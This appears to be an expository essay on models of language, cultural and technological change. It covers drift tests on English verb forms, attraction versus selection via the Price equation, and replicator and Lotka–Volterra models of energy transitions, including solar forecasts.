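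The size of the gap fits less well. At a mutation rate of 23%, the same equations put the groups at 36% and 64% or further apart, a gap of at least 28 percentage points. The pupils' gap was 16 points, which would require a mutation rate between about 24% and 32%, depending on σ. Confusing short syllables in an experiment is only a rough stand-in for changing one's accent, so a mismatch of this size isn't surprising. But the agreement shows little more than that the groups can differ in the model. The jocks can also lead in the model, and Kauhanen adds adults as a third group to explain why the burnouts did. Burnouts had more reason than jocks to avoid sounding like adults.

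### Testing for drift in old texts

All these models assume that something pushes speakers towards a form, but chance alone can also produce an S-shaped record. *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) gives a simulated example in which a form's share drifts up and down without selection. Averaging the shares within five long periods removes the fluctuations and leaves a neat S-curve.

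They then asked whether drift could explain real changes in English. Their main data came from the Corpus of Historical American English, a collection of more than 100,000 texts from 1810 to 2009. They found 36 verbs with two competing past tenses, such as "lighted" and "lit", and about 700,000 uses of them. For each verb, they divided the two centuries into 6 to 13 periods with roughly equal numbers of uses and calculated the share of the regular form in each.

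Their test, which geneticists had developed for gene frequencies, starts from the change in share between one period and the next. If the share is v₁ at time t₁ and v₂ at time t₂, the scaled change is

Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

Drift moves shares further when the two forms are about equally common and when more time passes. Dividing by the square root corrects for both, so under drift alone the values of Y scatter around zero with roughly the same spread throughout. A standard t-test then checks whether their average is too far from zero to be due to chance. The test will reject drift for a form that gains a little in almost every period, but not for one that rises and falls equally often.

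Newberry and colleagues rejected drift for six of the 36 verbs. "Lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove" were replacing regular forms, while "smelled" and "weaved" were replacing irregular ones. They estimated a false-discovery rate of 30%, so about two of the six are probably false positives. Drift could explain most of the other changes, including "spilt" to "spilled" and "burnt" to "burned", which earlier researchers had treated as examples of a general trend towards regular verbs.

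Some speakers may still have preferred "spilled", because selection is detectable only when it is strong compared with drift. Newberry and colleagues measure this relative strength by multiplying the fitness advantage by the effective population size (the size of an ideal population with the same amount of drift). The result was about 31 for "lit" but only 1.7 for "knit". They also found that drift was stronger for rarer verbs. Rare words may therefore change faster partly by chance, even if speakers' preferences about them are as strong as their preferences about common words.

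The irregular forms that gained ground suggest that a form's fitness can depend on other words. "Dove" gained on "dived" as cars made "drove" more common, and "quit" gained on "quitted" as people used "split" more. In all eleven cases where similar-sounding irregular verbs were becoming more common, the estimated selection favoured the irregular form. This is good evidence that rhyme influences selection, though many of the individual estimates are too weak to rule out drift.

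#### "Do" and "not"

Newberry and colleagues also studied older grammatical changes in British texts. English speakers once said "Say they?" and "They say not" instead of "Do they say?" and "They don't say". The test rejected drift for the spread of "do" in negative statements (p = 0.005) and negative commands (p = 0.003), but not in affirmative questions (p = 0.18) or negative questions (p = 0.27). Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency.

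This history is plausible, but the p-values are weak support for it. Failing to reject drift in questions does not show that drift was responsible. The result is also sensitive to the amount of data. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.77 for negative questions in the previous year's version of the study, *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016).

Medieval English speakers changed how they formed negatives, from "Ic ne secge" to "I ne seye not" and then to "I say not". The test rejected drift at both steps, which agrees with an old theory that people add words for emphasis until the emphasis wears off.

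### The choice of periods

To apply the test, researchers have to decide where one period ends and the next begins. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis of the 36 verbs with 13 ways of dividing the two centuries. Most divisions gave between three and seven verbs under selection, but not always the same verbs. The test detected selection for "snuck" in almost every division into periods with equal numbers of uses, but in none of the divisions into periods of equal length. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection in most of the divisions.

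The choice of time periods can hide a change, as it did for "burn". In the original analysis, the first period was long, and "burned" already made up 86% of the uses in it. Counted by decade, its share rises from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks more like strong selection than drift.

The test also has trouble with S-curves, the pattern linguists most expect to see. It assumes that the scaled changes follow a bell-shaped distribution, but an S-curve has many small changes and a few large ones. In simulations, Karjus and colleagues found that the test worked well for moderate selection. Under strong selection with only ten periods, it missed more than 90% of cases because the new form took over too quickly to leave many informative changes.

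Some of the counts were also wrong. Much of the apparent survival of "spilt" comes from its use as an adjective, as in "spilt milk". For "wet", 44% of the words counted as past tenses in the first period were something else.

#### A better test

Three of the four critics later helped develop a test that handles these problems better. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) fits a model in which, apart from drift, selection multiplies the odds of a form by eˢ in each generation. This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with s as the fitness advantage. The method allows for forms that disappear or take over, and it does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. To test whether drift could explain a change, the method compares the real history with 1,000 histories simulated without selection.

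Guerrero Montero and colleagues ran the method on the same 36 verbs with periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Ten verbs consistently showed selection. "Catch", "light", "wake" and "quit" were becoming more irregular, and "learn", "lean", "burn", "smell", "dwell" and "spill" more regular. This list contains only three of the original six verbs, and it includes "burn" and "spill", the best-known supposed cases of drift. The general conclusion of 2017 still holds up better than its examples, because drift remains hard to exclude for most of the 36 verbs.

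Comparing groups of verbs can also suggest why one form is selected over another. Verbs that end in "t" or "d" have an awkward regular past tense, as in "betted". In the larger Google collection, 9 of 19 such verbs were clearly moving towards the irregular form, compared with 7 of 34 other verbs (p = 0.031). Ease of pronunciation apparently often outweighs the advantage of a simple rule.

The same method can find when selection changed. In 1763 the Spanish academy replaced "ss" with "s". Using only the word counts, the method dated a change to 1775, when the estimated fitness disadvantage of the old spelling rose from 0.008 to 0.37. In two reforms of 1815, by contrast, the old spellings were already disappearing quickly when the academy ruled against them, and selection against them was weaker afterwards. An official reform can therefore coincide with a replacement that it did little to cause.

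### What word counts cannot identify

New words are harder to study than competing past tenses. If a newspaper archive doubles in size, the counts of "sneaked" and "snuck" both double and their shares stay the same. A new word without a clear rival has no such share to measure. Its count depends on how many people use it, how often they use it and how likely the archive is to record it. A word that 1% of people use ten times a week gives the same total as one that 10% use once a week.

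Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026), in *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, prove that some of these ambiguities remain however much text one collects. Counts alone can never separate how often users say a word from how likely the archive is to record it. The rates at which people adopt and abandon the word are also hard to separate while it is rare. In a simple version of their model, people adopt a word from its users at a rate β and abandon it at a rate μ (here a rate of giving up the word, not of mutation). The fraction P of people who use it then follows

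dP/dt = βP(1 − P) − μP = (β − μ)P − βP²

While P is small, the last term is negligible, so a word's growth rate depends almost entirely on β − μ. Consider one word with β = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, and another with β = 0.2 and μ = 0.1. When 1% of people use each word, their growth rates differ by only about 1%, but the first will level off at a third of the population and the second at half.

Contact between communities does not remove the ambiguity. The model represents contact with a coupling strength κ, but while a word is rare, only the product βκ affects its spread from one community to another. A lower adoption rate β with stronger coupling therefore gives the same curves.

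Area and colleagues fitted their model to 144 candidate new words in the Spanish-language press and found that very different combinations of rates gave nearly identical curves. When they predicted each country's counts from those of the other countries, a baseline that assumed a constant rate of use did better than the models of spread for 84% to 94% of the words. They do not take this as evidence that the words failed to spread by contact, because the counts could not have settled the question. Settling it would require an independent measure of how often users say a word, clearer differences between regions and repeated observations of the same speakers.

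## Beliefs that are rebuilt rather than copied

The replicator equation suits first names and past tenses because people can reproduce them exactly. Many other parts of culture pass between people less directly. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but cannot observe its meaning. When an adult looks at a terrier and says "what a nice dog", the child has to work out that the word covers poodles but not cats.

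In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue that people reconstruct many ideas instead of copying them. Reconstruction can keep a tradition stable even when learning is inaccurate. For example, students taking notes usually correct a lecturer's spelling mistake, so the right spelling persists even though the lecturer didn't use it. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but they settle on much the same typical red because they have similar colour vision.

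The anthropologist Dan Sperber called such end points *attractors* in 1996. *Attraction* is systematic change during transmission that moves copies towards an attractor. It allows a form to gain share without producing more copies than its rivals, because copies of other forms turn into it. If Sperber is right, a tradition's long life is not evidence that people copy it faithfully or that selection maintains it.

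### The Price equation

George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on animal contests, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from changes during copying. Let x be any measurable property, such as the length of an arrow or the strength of a belief. Let w be the number of copies that a member of the population leaves, which is 1 + f in the earlier notation for separate generations. Then

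change in the mean of x = [Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)] / (mean of w)

The covariance, Cov(w, x), is the mean of wx minus the product of the means of w and x. It is positive if members with a high x leave more copies, so it measures selection. Δx is the difference in x between a copy and its original. E(w Δx) is the average of that difference, counted once for every copy, so it measures the change during transmission.

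Suppose half the population has a form valued 0 and half has a form valued 1. Each instance of the first form leaves 1 copy, and each instance of the second leaves 1.2, so the mean of w is 1.1. The selection term is (0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 0.045, which raises the mean of x from 0.50 to 0.545. If copying is exact, this is the final mean. But if every copy shifts 20% of the way towards 0, copies of the second form have a value of 0.8. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2)/1.1 = −0.109, and the mean ends at 0.436. Someone who saw only the fall from 0.50 to 0.436 might conclude that people preferred the form valued 0, even though they preferred the form valued 1.

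If the slide continues and the number of copies stays at 1 + 0.2x, the descendants of the second form eventually make up about 72% of the population, but by then their value has fallen almost to 0, so the form's original content has disappeared.

The Price equation holds for any population because it is bookkeeping, and for the same reason it cannot forecast anything without a theory of both terms. If copying is exact and x is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance in fitness, which gives the earlier result about rising mean fitness. (Economists split productivity growth among firms in a similar way.)

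### Strong attractors produce discrete variants

Sperber had argued that attraction would overwhelm any effect of selection. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that beliefs vary continuously, that people reconstruct them, and that attraction is much stronger than selection. They then used the Price equation to work out the consequences.

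Henrich and Boyd use belief about the moon as an example. A person at x = 0 thinks the moon is a conscious being with moods and goals, while a person at x = 1 thinks it is a big rock that obeys physical laws. Someone in between might think that physics controls the moon's path but that its colour shows its mood. Henrich and Boyd assume that such mixtures are harder to think about, so 0 and 1 are attractors.

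In each time step, everyone picks another person to learn from. The probability of picking someone with belief x is proportional to 1 + sx, so people with beliefs near 1 have a small advantage, perhaps because they are more successful. The learner then infers that person's belief with a bias. If x is below some threshold, the learner ends up closer to 0 than that person, at x − β₀x. If x is above it, the learner ends up closer to 1, at x + β₁(1 − x).

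When β₀ and β₁ are both 0.5, each round of learning halves the distance to the nearer attractor. After five rounds only about 3% of the distance is left, and nearly everyone believes either 0 or 1. Those who copy a 0 now stay at 0 and those who copy a 1 stay at 1, so the transmission term has almost vanished. If p is the share of people at 1, selection changes it by

Δp = s p(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with two variants and a fitness advantage of s. The approximation improves as attraction gets stronger relative to selection. In this model, the equation works because attraction is strong, even though strong attraction had seemed to be a reason to reject it.

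Henrich and Boyd checked the approximation by simulating 200 people with s = 0.05, a threshold of 0.6 and beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40% of the people started above the threshold. Under the replicator equation, that share reaches 90% in just over 50 steps. The average of ten simulations followed the equation closely, but a single run strayed from it because of drift. With fewer people, a weaker advantage or a higher threshold, drift was more likely to move the whole population to 0.

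Farm contracts in Illinois suggest that a continuous quantity can collapse into a few variants in practice. Landowners and tenant farmers could divide a crop in any proportion, and land quality varies widely, but Henrich and Boyd cite a 1998 study in which the overwhelming majority of contracts gave the landowner either half or two thirds.

### When selection does not decide the outcome

Henrich and Boyd's result needs at least two attractors. If there is only one, everyone ends up there, leaving no variation for selection to act on. The concept of red may be an example, to the extent that shared colour vision fixes its meaning.

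In their reply, *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) argued that both attraction and selection affect the final outcome. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) trace the disagreement mainly to two assumptions.

Henrich and Boyd assume that the belief people most like to copy is itself an attractor. Claidière and Sperber give smoking as a counterexample. Beginners may copy a light smoker, but then drift towards either no cigarettes or about 25 a day. Selection can still influence which attractor more people end up at, so the replicator equation may correctly describe the share of people with each habit, even though light smoking, the most copied habit, has disappeared.

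Henrich and Boyd also assume that attraction is deterministic, so a learner who copies someone above the threshold never ends up below it. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, so some learners do cross. Crossing is a form of mutation, and the replicator–mutator equation shows how much crossing selection can offset. Suppose the belief at 1 has an advantage of 5%, and a fraction u of those who copy it end up at 0, while nobody crosses the other way. If u is 2%, the belief at 1 settles at a share of 58%. If u is more than about 4.8%, the belief dies out, even though people still prefer to learn from those who hold it.

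Claidière and colleagues give an invented example in which English speakers first pronounce "data" as "dar-ta", as in Latin, but "day-ta" fits English better. The table shows how many later uses each use causes.

| Each use of | Later uses of "dar-ta" | Later uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each use of a pronunciation causes five more of the same, so reproduction alone would not change the shares. But if "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, its share reaches 86% after 40 time steps and stays there.

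Claidière and colleagues point out that their calculation becomes the replicator equation when the two off-diagonal numbers are zero, and conclude that selection is a special case of attraction. As long as no number in the table is negative, the calculation is also the replicator–mutator equation in another notation. Each "dar-ta" causes 9 later uses in total and each "day-ta" only 5.1, so "dar-ta" is the fitter form. It loses because 44% of its copies turn into "day-ta", while only 2% of "day-ta" copies turn into "dar-ta".

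Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this broad definition makes "attraction" cover any directional change in culture. They prefer to use the word only for transformation during transmission. Under that definition, much of the theoretical dispute becomes a question of how often learners change one form into another and in which direction, which researchers can measure.

### Inaccurate learners, accurate populations

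Selection can also work on culture when individuals copy inaccurately. In a second model by Henrich and Boyd, each learner observes ten people, misjudges each one's belief 20% of the time, and adopts whichever belief seems more common. If everyone in the population holds the same belief, only about 2% of learners get it wrong, because a few misjudgments don't change which belief seems more common. Children in Nowak's grammar model needed to be much more accurate, since each learned from a single parent. Copying the majority also helps whichever belief is already common, so the outcome can depend on the starting shares, as it does in the coordination game.

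Their third model has no exact copies at all. Everyone in a group of N people tries to imitate the most skilled member, for example at making arrows. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread β, and a few do better than the person they imitated. The average skill then changes in each step by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

If α is five times β, skill improves only in groups of more than about 83 people. No two people have the same level of skill, so there are no variants whose shares the replicator equation could track. The Price equation still applies, and its selection term can outweigh the losses in transmission.

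### Weak preferences that always point the same way

In Henrich and Boyd's first model, learners always favour the same belief. Social influence can instead have no fixed direction, as when people copy whatever the majority or a celebrity believes. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson (2025) combine this kind of influence with a preference for one form, A. In each step, a fraction α of the people without A switch to it regardless of what others do, much like the outside push in the equation for spelling reforms.

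They study majority copying and the copying of influential people, each with two discrete forms and with a continuous trait. In three of the four cases, the population ends up at or around A however small α is. When there are two forms, copying influential people speeds this up. Influential people are no more likely than others to favour A, so copying them only adds drift. Drift helps A to take over because the preference keeps A from dying out.

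The exception is majority copying with two forms. If each person adopts the majority view among three others, the share p of A changes by

Δp = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

A always takes over if α is above 12.5%. If α is 5%, A takes over only from a starting share above about 44%, and otherwise its share settles at about 6%. A small increase in a preference could therefore cause a sudden change after a long period of apparent stability.

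This complements the 2002 result. A weak force, whether selection or something else, can decide the outcome if it is the only one that consistently favours one form over another.

### Measuring attraction with transmission chains

In a transmission chain, one person reads a text and passes on a version of it, the next person sees only that version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Because every version has exactly one successor, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and any change in the text comes from transmission.

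Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues with chains of 13 people. The first person learned random pairings of invented words and colours, and each later person learned the pairings the previous person produced. The words gradually came to divide up the colours as the words of real languages do.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of language models. They asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each model and task, they ran five chains of 50 steps from each of 20 texts written by people, or 1,800 chains in all. After every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

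To measure attraction, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = a + b × initial value

The attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, a/(1 − b), and its strength is 1 − b. For example, if difficulty is measured as the years of schooling a reader needs, with a = 12 and b = 0.2, the attractor is at 15 years and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 5 years ends at 13, and one that starts at 20 ends at 16.

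Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Changes in other properties varied by model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Results after one step did not always predict later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

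The measure of strength can be misleading, because if the final texts were random and unrelated to the initial ones, b would be zero and the attractor would appear to have the maximum strength of 1. Fitting a straight line can also identify only one attractor, but in chains of the two Llama 3 models, positivity split into two separate peaks. This looks more like Henrich and Boyd's moon beliefs, where selection could act on the shares of the two groups, than like convergence on a single point.

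Acerbi and Mesoudi know of only one experiment that directly compared attraction and selection, Eriksson and Coultas's study of disgusting stories. When participants retold the stories, disgusting details survived better than others. When participants instead chose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, the less disgusting material vanished. Acerbi and Mesoudi infer that selection had the larger effect, though that result depends on how much choice the experimenters offered.

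Historical records may help to distinguish attraction from selection. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which attraction alone gathers a scattered population around one form and keeps it there. Copies differ greatly from their originals at first, then resemble them more closely as the population nears that form. Under selection with random copying errors, the resemblance stays about the same throughout. Larger populations also converge sooner under selection, whereas population size makes no difference under attraction. Close resemblance between copies and originals late in a tradition's history may therefore be a result of the tradition's stability rather than its cause.

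### Copying depends on what counts as a variant

Two people who tell the story of Cinderella will not use the same sentences, but both will probably include the stepmother and the prince. People copy the plot and reconstruct the wording. The replicator equation could therefore describe competition between Cinderella and other tales but fail to describe competition between versions of a sentence. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) argues that cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance to very different degrees, and that this seriously weakens hopes for a single Darwinian theory of culture.

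The same data can count as selection or as attraction, depending on what is treated as the variant. In an experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, people passed several stories along a chain. Stories about social relationships survived largely intact, and the others almost disappeared. If each story is a variant, this is selection, because some stories were passed on and others mostly were not. If the variant is everything that one person remembers, it is attraction, because each person turned a mixed set of stories into a more social one.

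## Energy and transport technologies

Here the variants are technologies that do the same job, such as horses and cars. A technology's share is usually its fraction of the equipment in use. Buying a car does not copy it, but each purchase helps pay for more factories and shows other people that cars work. A technology that is already common can therefore add more units than a rare one with the same appeal.

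### Horses, cars and the straight line

Cars made up 1% of American road vehicles shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses and mules outside farms. In *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, Nakicenovic (1987) plotted the log-odds of cars' share over time and found a nearly straight line.

Three dates allow a rough check of this. The log-odds of the cars' share rise by 4.6 between 1% and 50%, which took about 15 years, or 0.3 per year. From 1917 to 1930 they rose by ln(23/0.3) = 4.3, or 0.33 per year. The cars' advantage was therefore about the same before and after the midpoint, although Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1914 and a world war followed.

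The horse figures are estimates, and Nakicenovic points out that a wagon often needed more than one horse. If every horse-drawn vehicle had two horses, the log-odds would be higher by ln 2, or about 0.7, at every date. This would only move the midpoint about two years earlier and would leave the slope unchanged.

J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry of General Electric had proposed in 1971 that replacements of one technology by another generally follow this pattern. With x as the share of the new technology, their formula is

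ln(x/(1 − x)) = at + b

This is the solution of the replicator equation for two variants, where the constant a is the fitness advantage. Fisher and Pry also assumed, more boldly, that a new technology with a few percent of the market will go on to replace the old one completely at the same rate.

The rates differ widely. Closed bodies went from 1% to 50% of American car production in ten years, an advantage of 0.46 per year. Coal, oil and other commercial energy sources took about 80 years to go from 1% to 50% of American energy use, replacing wood, animal feed, wind and water, an advantage of 0.06 per year. The timing also depends on whether the shares refer to sales or to equipment in use. Cars reached half of road vehicle production in 1914 and half of the vehicles on the road in 1917.

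### Choosing the competitors afterwards

Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, recounts an objection by Frank Geels, who studies technological transitions. Geels pointed out that horses and cars were not the only means of transport, and that electric trams and bicycles also influenced the rise of the car, although neither became dominant.

If fitnesses are constant, the ratio of cars to horses depends only on their two fitnesses, so leaving out trams does not bias the comparison. But a forecaster in 1900 would not have known that cars would be the main competitor to horses.

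Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2019), in *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies*, had the same advantage of hindsight. They fitted a replicator model to the shares of Android and the iPhone from 2009 to 2017, and left out other phone systems because these two later came to dominate. Their predictions for the last seven quarters were typically off by about half a percentage point, but they gave the model the actual prices and research spending for those quarters, and the shares were already levelling off.

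Studying only technologies whose success is already known also makes Fisher and Pry's assumption look safer than it is. A collection of completed replacements would leave out motor ships, which entered the American merchant fleet in the 1920s and still made up little more than a tenth of its tonnage some sixty years later.

### Several technologies at once

With more than two technologies, the log-odds of a share no longer follow a straight line even if all fitnesses are constant. Let r be the average fitness of the rivals of technology i, weighted by their shares. Since fᵢ − m = (1 − xᵢ)(fᵢ − r), the replicator equation gives

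rate of change of ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)) = fᵢ − r

As the fitter rivals gain share relative to the less fit ones, r rises and the line bends downwards. This is why variant B in the first worked example gained share and then lost it.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, dealt with this by adding a rule. Each energy source follows one straight line as it rises and another as it falls, except that the oldest source still growing gets whatever share the others leave. A newcomer therefore has no effect on sources already in decline, whereas under the replicator equation with constant fitnesses, a fit newcomer would speed up the decline of all of them. Their curve-fitting method thus resembles the replicator equation but is not equivalent to it.

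Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 historical cases and reported that the model fitted them consistently well. In an earlier summary with the same title, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) estimated the curves for world energy using only data from 1900 to 1920, then extended them by fifty years. The curves stayed close to the data except for natural gas, where the error at the end of the period was about 7%.

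Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecasts did much worse. In 1979 they expected a relatively rapid end to coal and a negligible role for solar energy over the next fifty years. In 2025 coal still generated 33% of the world's electricity, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember. That year solar panels contributed more than any other source to the growth of the world's energy supply, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

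Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their projections exploratory. For solar energy, for example, they had no record to measure, so they relied on the pace of earlier energy sources, which had taken about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. Mercure argues that such a rate depends on the particular pair of technologies and the choices people had at the time, so it cannot be applied to another pair.

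### Technologies as competing species

The biologist Alfred Lotka and the mathematician Vito Volterra developed equations for interacting species in the 1920s. If nᵢ is the number of individuals of species i, then

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (rᵢ + bᵢ₁n₁ + bᵢ₂n₂ + …)

Here rᵢ is the growth rate of species i when all species are rare, and bᵢⱼ, which is negative for competitors, is the effect of each individual of species j on the growth rate of species i. Marchetti (1983), in *The Automobile in a System Context*, used equations of this kind to describe the spread of cars in nine countries.

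To see the connection with shares, write the replicator equation in pairs, as for people who imitate each other. If αᵢⱼ is the advantage of technology i over technology j, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + …)

Now suppose that demand fixes the total number of units, N, and makes it grow at a rate g. Since nᵢ = xᵢN, the numbers follow

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ [g + (αᵢ₁n₁ + αᵢ₂n₂ + …)/N]

This is the Lotka–Volterra equation with rᵢ = g and bᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ/N. (If N grows, the b's shrink over time.)

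A more general equivalence holds for any payoff matrix. Choose the last of n variants as a yardstick and follow the ratios yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ. Each ratio grows at the rate fᵢ − fₙ. Writing out the fitnesses as payoffs gives

dyᵢ/dt = xₙyᵢ [(aᵢₙ − aₙₙ) + (aᵢ₁ − aₙ₁)y₁ + (aᵢ₂ − aₙ₂)y₂ + …]

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 variants. The factor xₙ is the same for every ratio, so it changes the speed but not the path. What remains is a Lotka–Volterra system with one species fewer than there are variants.

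Hawk–Dove is the simplest example. If y is the ratio of hawks to doves, then with the payoffs used earlier, y changes at the rate y(1 − y), apart from the common factor. This is the equation for a single species that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. Here the limit is y = 1, which means equal numbers of hawks and doves.

### A replicator model of power stations

Researchers use the Future Technology Transformations (FTT) models, which use the pairwise equation, to study policies such as carbon taxes and subsidies. Mercure introduced the electricity model in *FTT:Power* (2012). The version used in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (Burton, Nijsse and Salter, 2025) covers 22 ways of generating or storing electricity in 71 regions.

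In Mercure's derivation, the yearly flow from technology j to technology i is the product of four quantities:

- the number of units of all kinds that wear out in a year
- the fraction of those units that belong to j
- the fraction of buyers who prefer i to j
- the fraction of buyers who can actually get i, which equals i's part of the industry's total production capacity

Mercure compares the last of these to local shops that each have room for only some of the products on the market. Manufacturers build new capacity from the proceeds of earlier sales, so capacity grows roughly in line with the number of units in use. This makes the flow proportional to the share of i as well as to the share of j. Subtracting the flow in the other direction and adding up over all rivals gives

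dxᵢ/dt = sum over j of xᵢxⱼ (AᵢⱼFᵢⱼ − AⱼᵢFⱼᵢ)

The matrix A describes how fast equipment can turn over:

Aᵢⱼ = K/(tᵢτⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the time it takes to build a unit of the technology that gains, τⱼ is the lifetime of the one that loses, and K is the average building time, which falls as quickly built technologies spread. (*Mathematical formulation*, in the FTT documentation, has the indices the other way round, as does the formula in the 2012 paper. That would make a technology's growth depend on how fast its rival can be built, which contradicts the 2012 paper's own explanation in words.)

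The matrix F describes what buyers prefer. Costs differ from site to site and buyer to buyer, so the cheaper technology on average is not the cheaper one for everybody:

Fᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp((Cᵢ − Cⱼ)/σ))

C is the average cost and σ measures how much costs vary. If i is cheaper than j by 1.4 times σ, 80% of buyers prefer i. The formula is the same as the one for noisy choice in the laboratory games. For power stations, C is the *levelised cost*, which is the cost of building and running a plant over its life divided by the electricity it produces, with later years counting for less. The modellers also add a correction for all non-cost factors, and choose its size so that the model continues recent trends.

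Suppose a new kind of power station takes one year to build and an old kind takes four. Both last 30 years, and 80% of buyers prefer the new one. While the new kind is rare, its advantage is 0.1 per year. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this advantage.

| Assumption | Starting advantage per year |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.10 |
| All buyers prefer the new kind | 0.13 |
| The new kind takes two years to build | 0.05 |
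| Old plants last 15 years | 0.21 |

Turnover matters more here than buyers' preferences. Once most buyers want the new technology, making it more attractive has little effect, while a delay of one year halves its advantage. Short lifetimes also help explain why cars spread so much faster than new sources of energy.

The advantage changes even if costs and preferences stay constant. In the first row, it falls from 0.1 to 0.04 by the time the new kind has half the market. Building quickly gives a technology a larger share of the industry's capacity than of the equipment in use, but this gain disappears as the industry comes to build mainly that technology. The model therefore does not generally predict a straight line in log-odds.

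The equation also leaves out most of the effect of growing demand, because Mercure assumes that building times do not differ much. In the example they differ fourfold, and demand growth of 3% a year would add another 0.09 to the starting advantage. The omission seems serious for solar power, whose growth in 2025 equalled 75% of the growth in the world's electricity demand.

Mercure lists other limits. The derivation holds only if products and the factories that make them last for similar lengths of time, which rules out mobile phones. It also does not cover inventions. A share of zero cannot grow, so modellers have to add a small amount of offshore wind, for example, in countries that have none.

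### Falling costs and lock-in

Technologies tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. FTT represents this with

C = C₀ (W/W₀)⁻ᵇ

where W is the total amount ever built and C₀ is the cost when that total was W₀. Each doubling of W multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Burton and colleagues' central values of b are 0.319 for solar panels and 0.194 for onshore wind, so a doubling makes solar about 20% cheaper and wind about 13% cheaper. The uncertainty is large. Their range for solar runs from 11% to 28%.

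Through learning, more sales lower a technology's cost, which raises the fraction of buyers who prefer it and so leads to more sales. This is positive frequency dependence, as in the coordination game, and it can lock a market into the worse of two technologies.

Suppose technologies A and B both get 20% cheaper with each doubling of experience. A starts at a cost of 100 and B at 80, so B is always cheaper at equal experience. But A happened to start earlier. Its experience has doubled three times, and it now costs 51. B's has doubled once, and it costs 64. Most buyers therefore choose A, and A keeps gaining experience.

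B can still catch up, because doubling a small total takes much less production than doubling a large one. One more doubling would bring B's cost level with A's, and another would lower it to 41. If a government pays for those doublings, B can then spread without further help. Mercure describes this as an "avalanche" that begins once a technology passes a threshold of competitiveness. In the model, lock-in therefore lasts only until someone pays for the alternative's early, expensive units. Coal is easier to overtake because it has already been through so many doublings that more experience would lower its cost very little.

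### Solar power in 2025

In 2023 modellers used FTT:Power to forecast the world's electricity supply, assuming that governments would adopt no new climate policies. In this forecast, solar power became the main source by the middle of the century. They also ran the model many times with different assumptions about costs, interest rates, delays and other inputs. In 72% of these runs, solar generated more than half of the world's electricity in 2050. That percentage depends on the ranges they chose for the inputs, so it is not quite a probability. In the main scenario that the IEA published in 2021, solar's share reached only 20% by 2050.

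Ember's figures show how fast solar has grown since. The total for all electricity comes from the same review, as reported by Argus Media.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power (terawatt-hours) | 2,142 | 2,778 |
| All electricity (terawatt-hours) | 30,930 | 31,779 |
| Solar share | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Log-odds of the solar share | −2.60 | −2.35 |

The log-odds rose by 0.25 in one year and have to rise by another 2.35 to reach zero, where solar has half the total. At a constant 0.25 per year, this would take a little over nine years, until about 2034.

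The 2023 forecast requires much less. Solar needs an average gain of 0.09 per year from now on to generate half of the world's electricity in 2050. At the 2025 rate, it would pass the 20% share in the IEA's old scenario before 2030. The recent data therefore favour the FTT forecast over that scenario, but it is too early to tell whether solar will dominate.

#### Why 2034 is not a forecast

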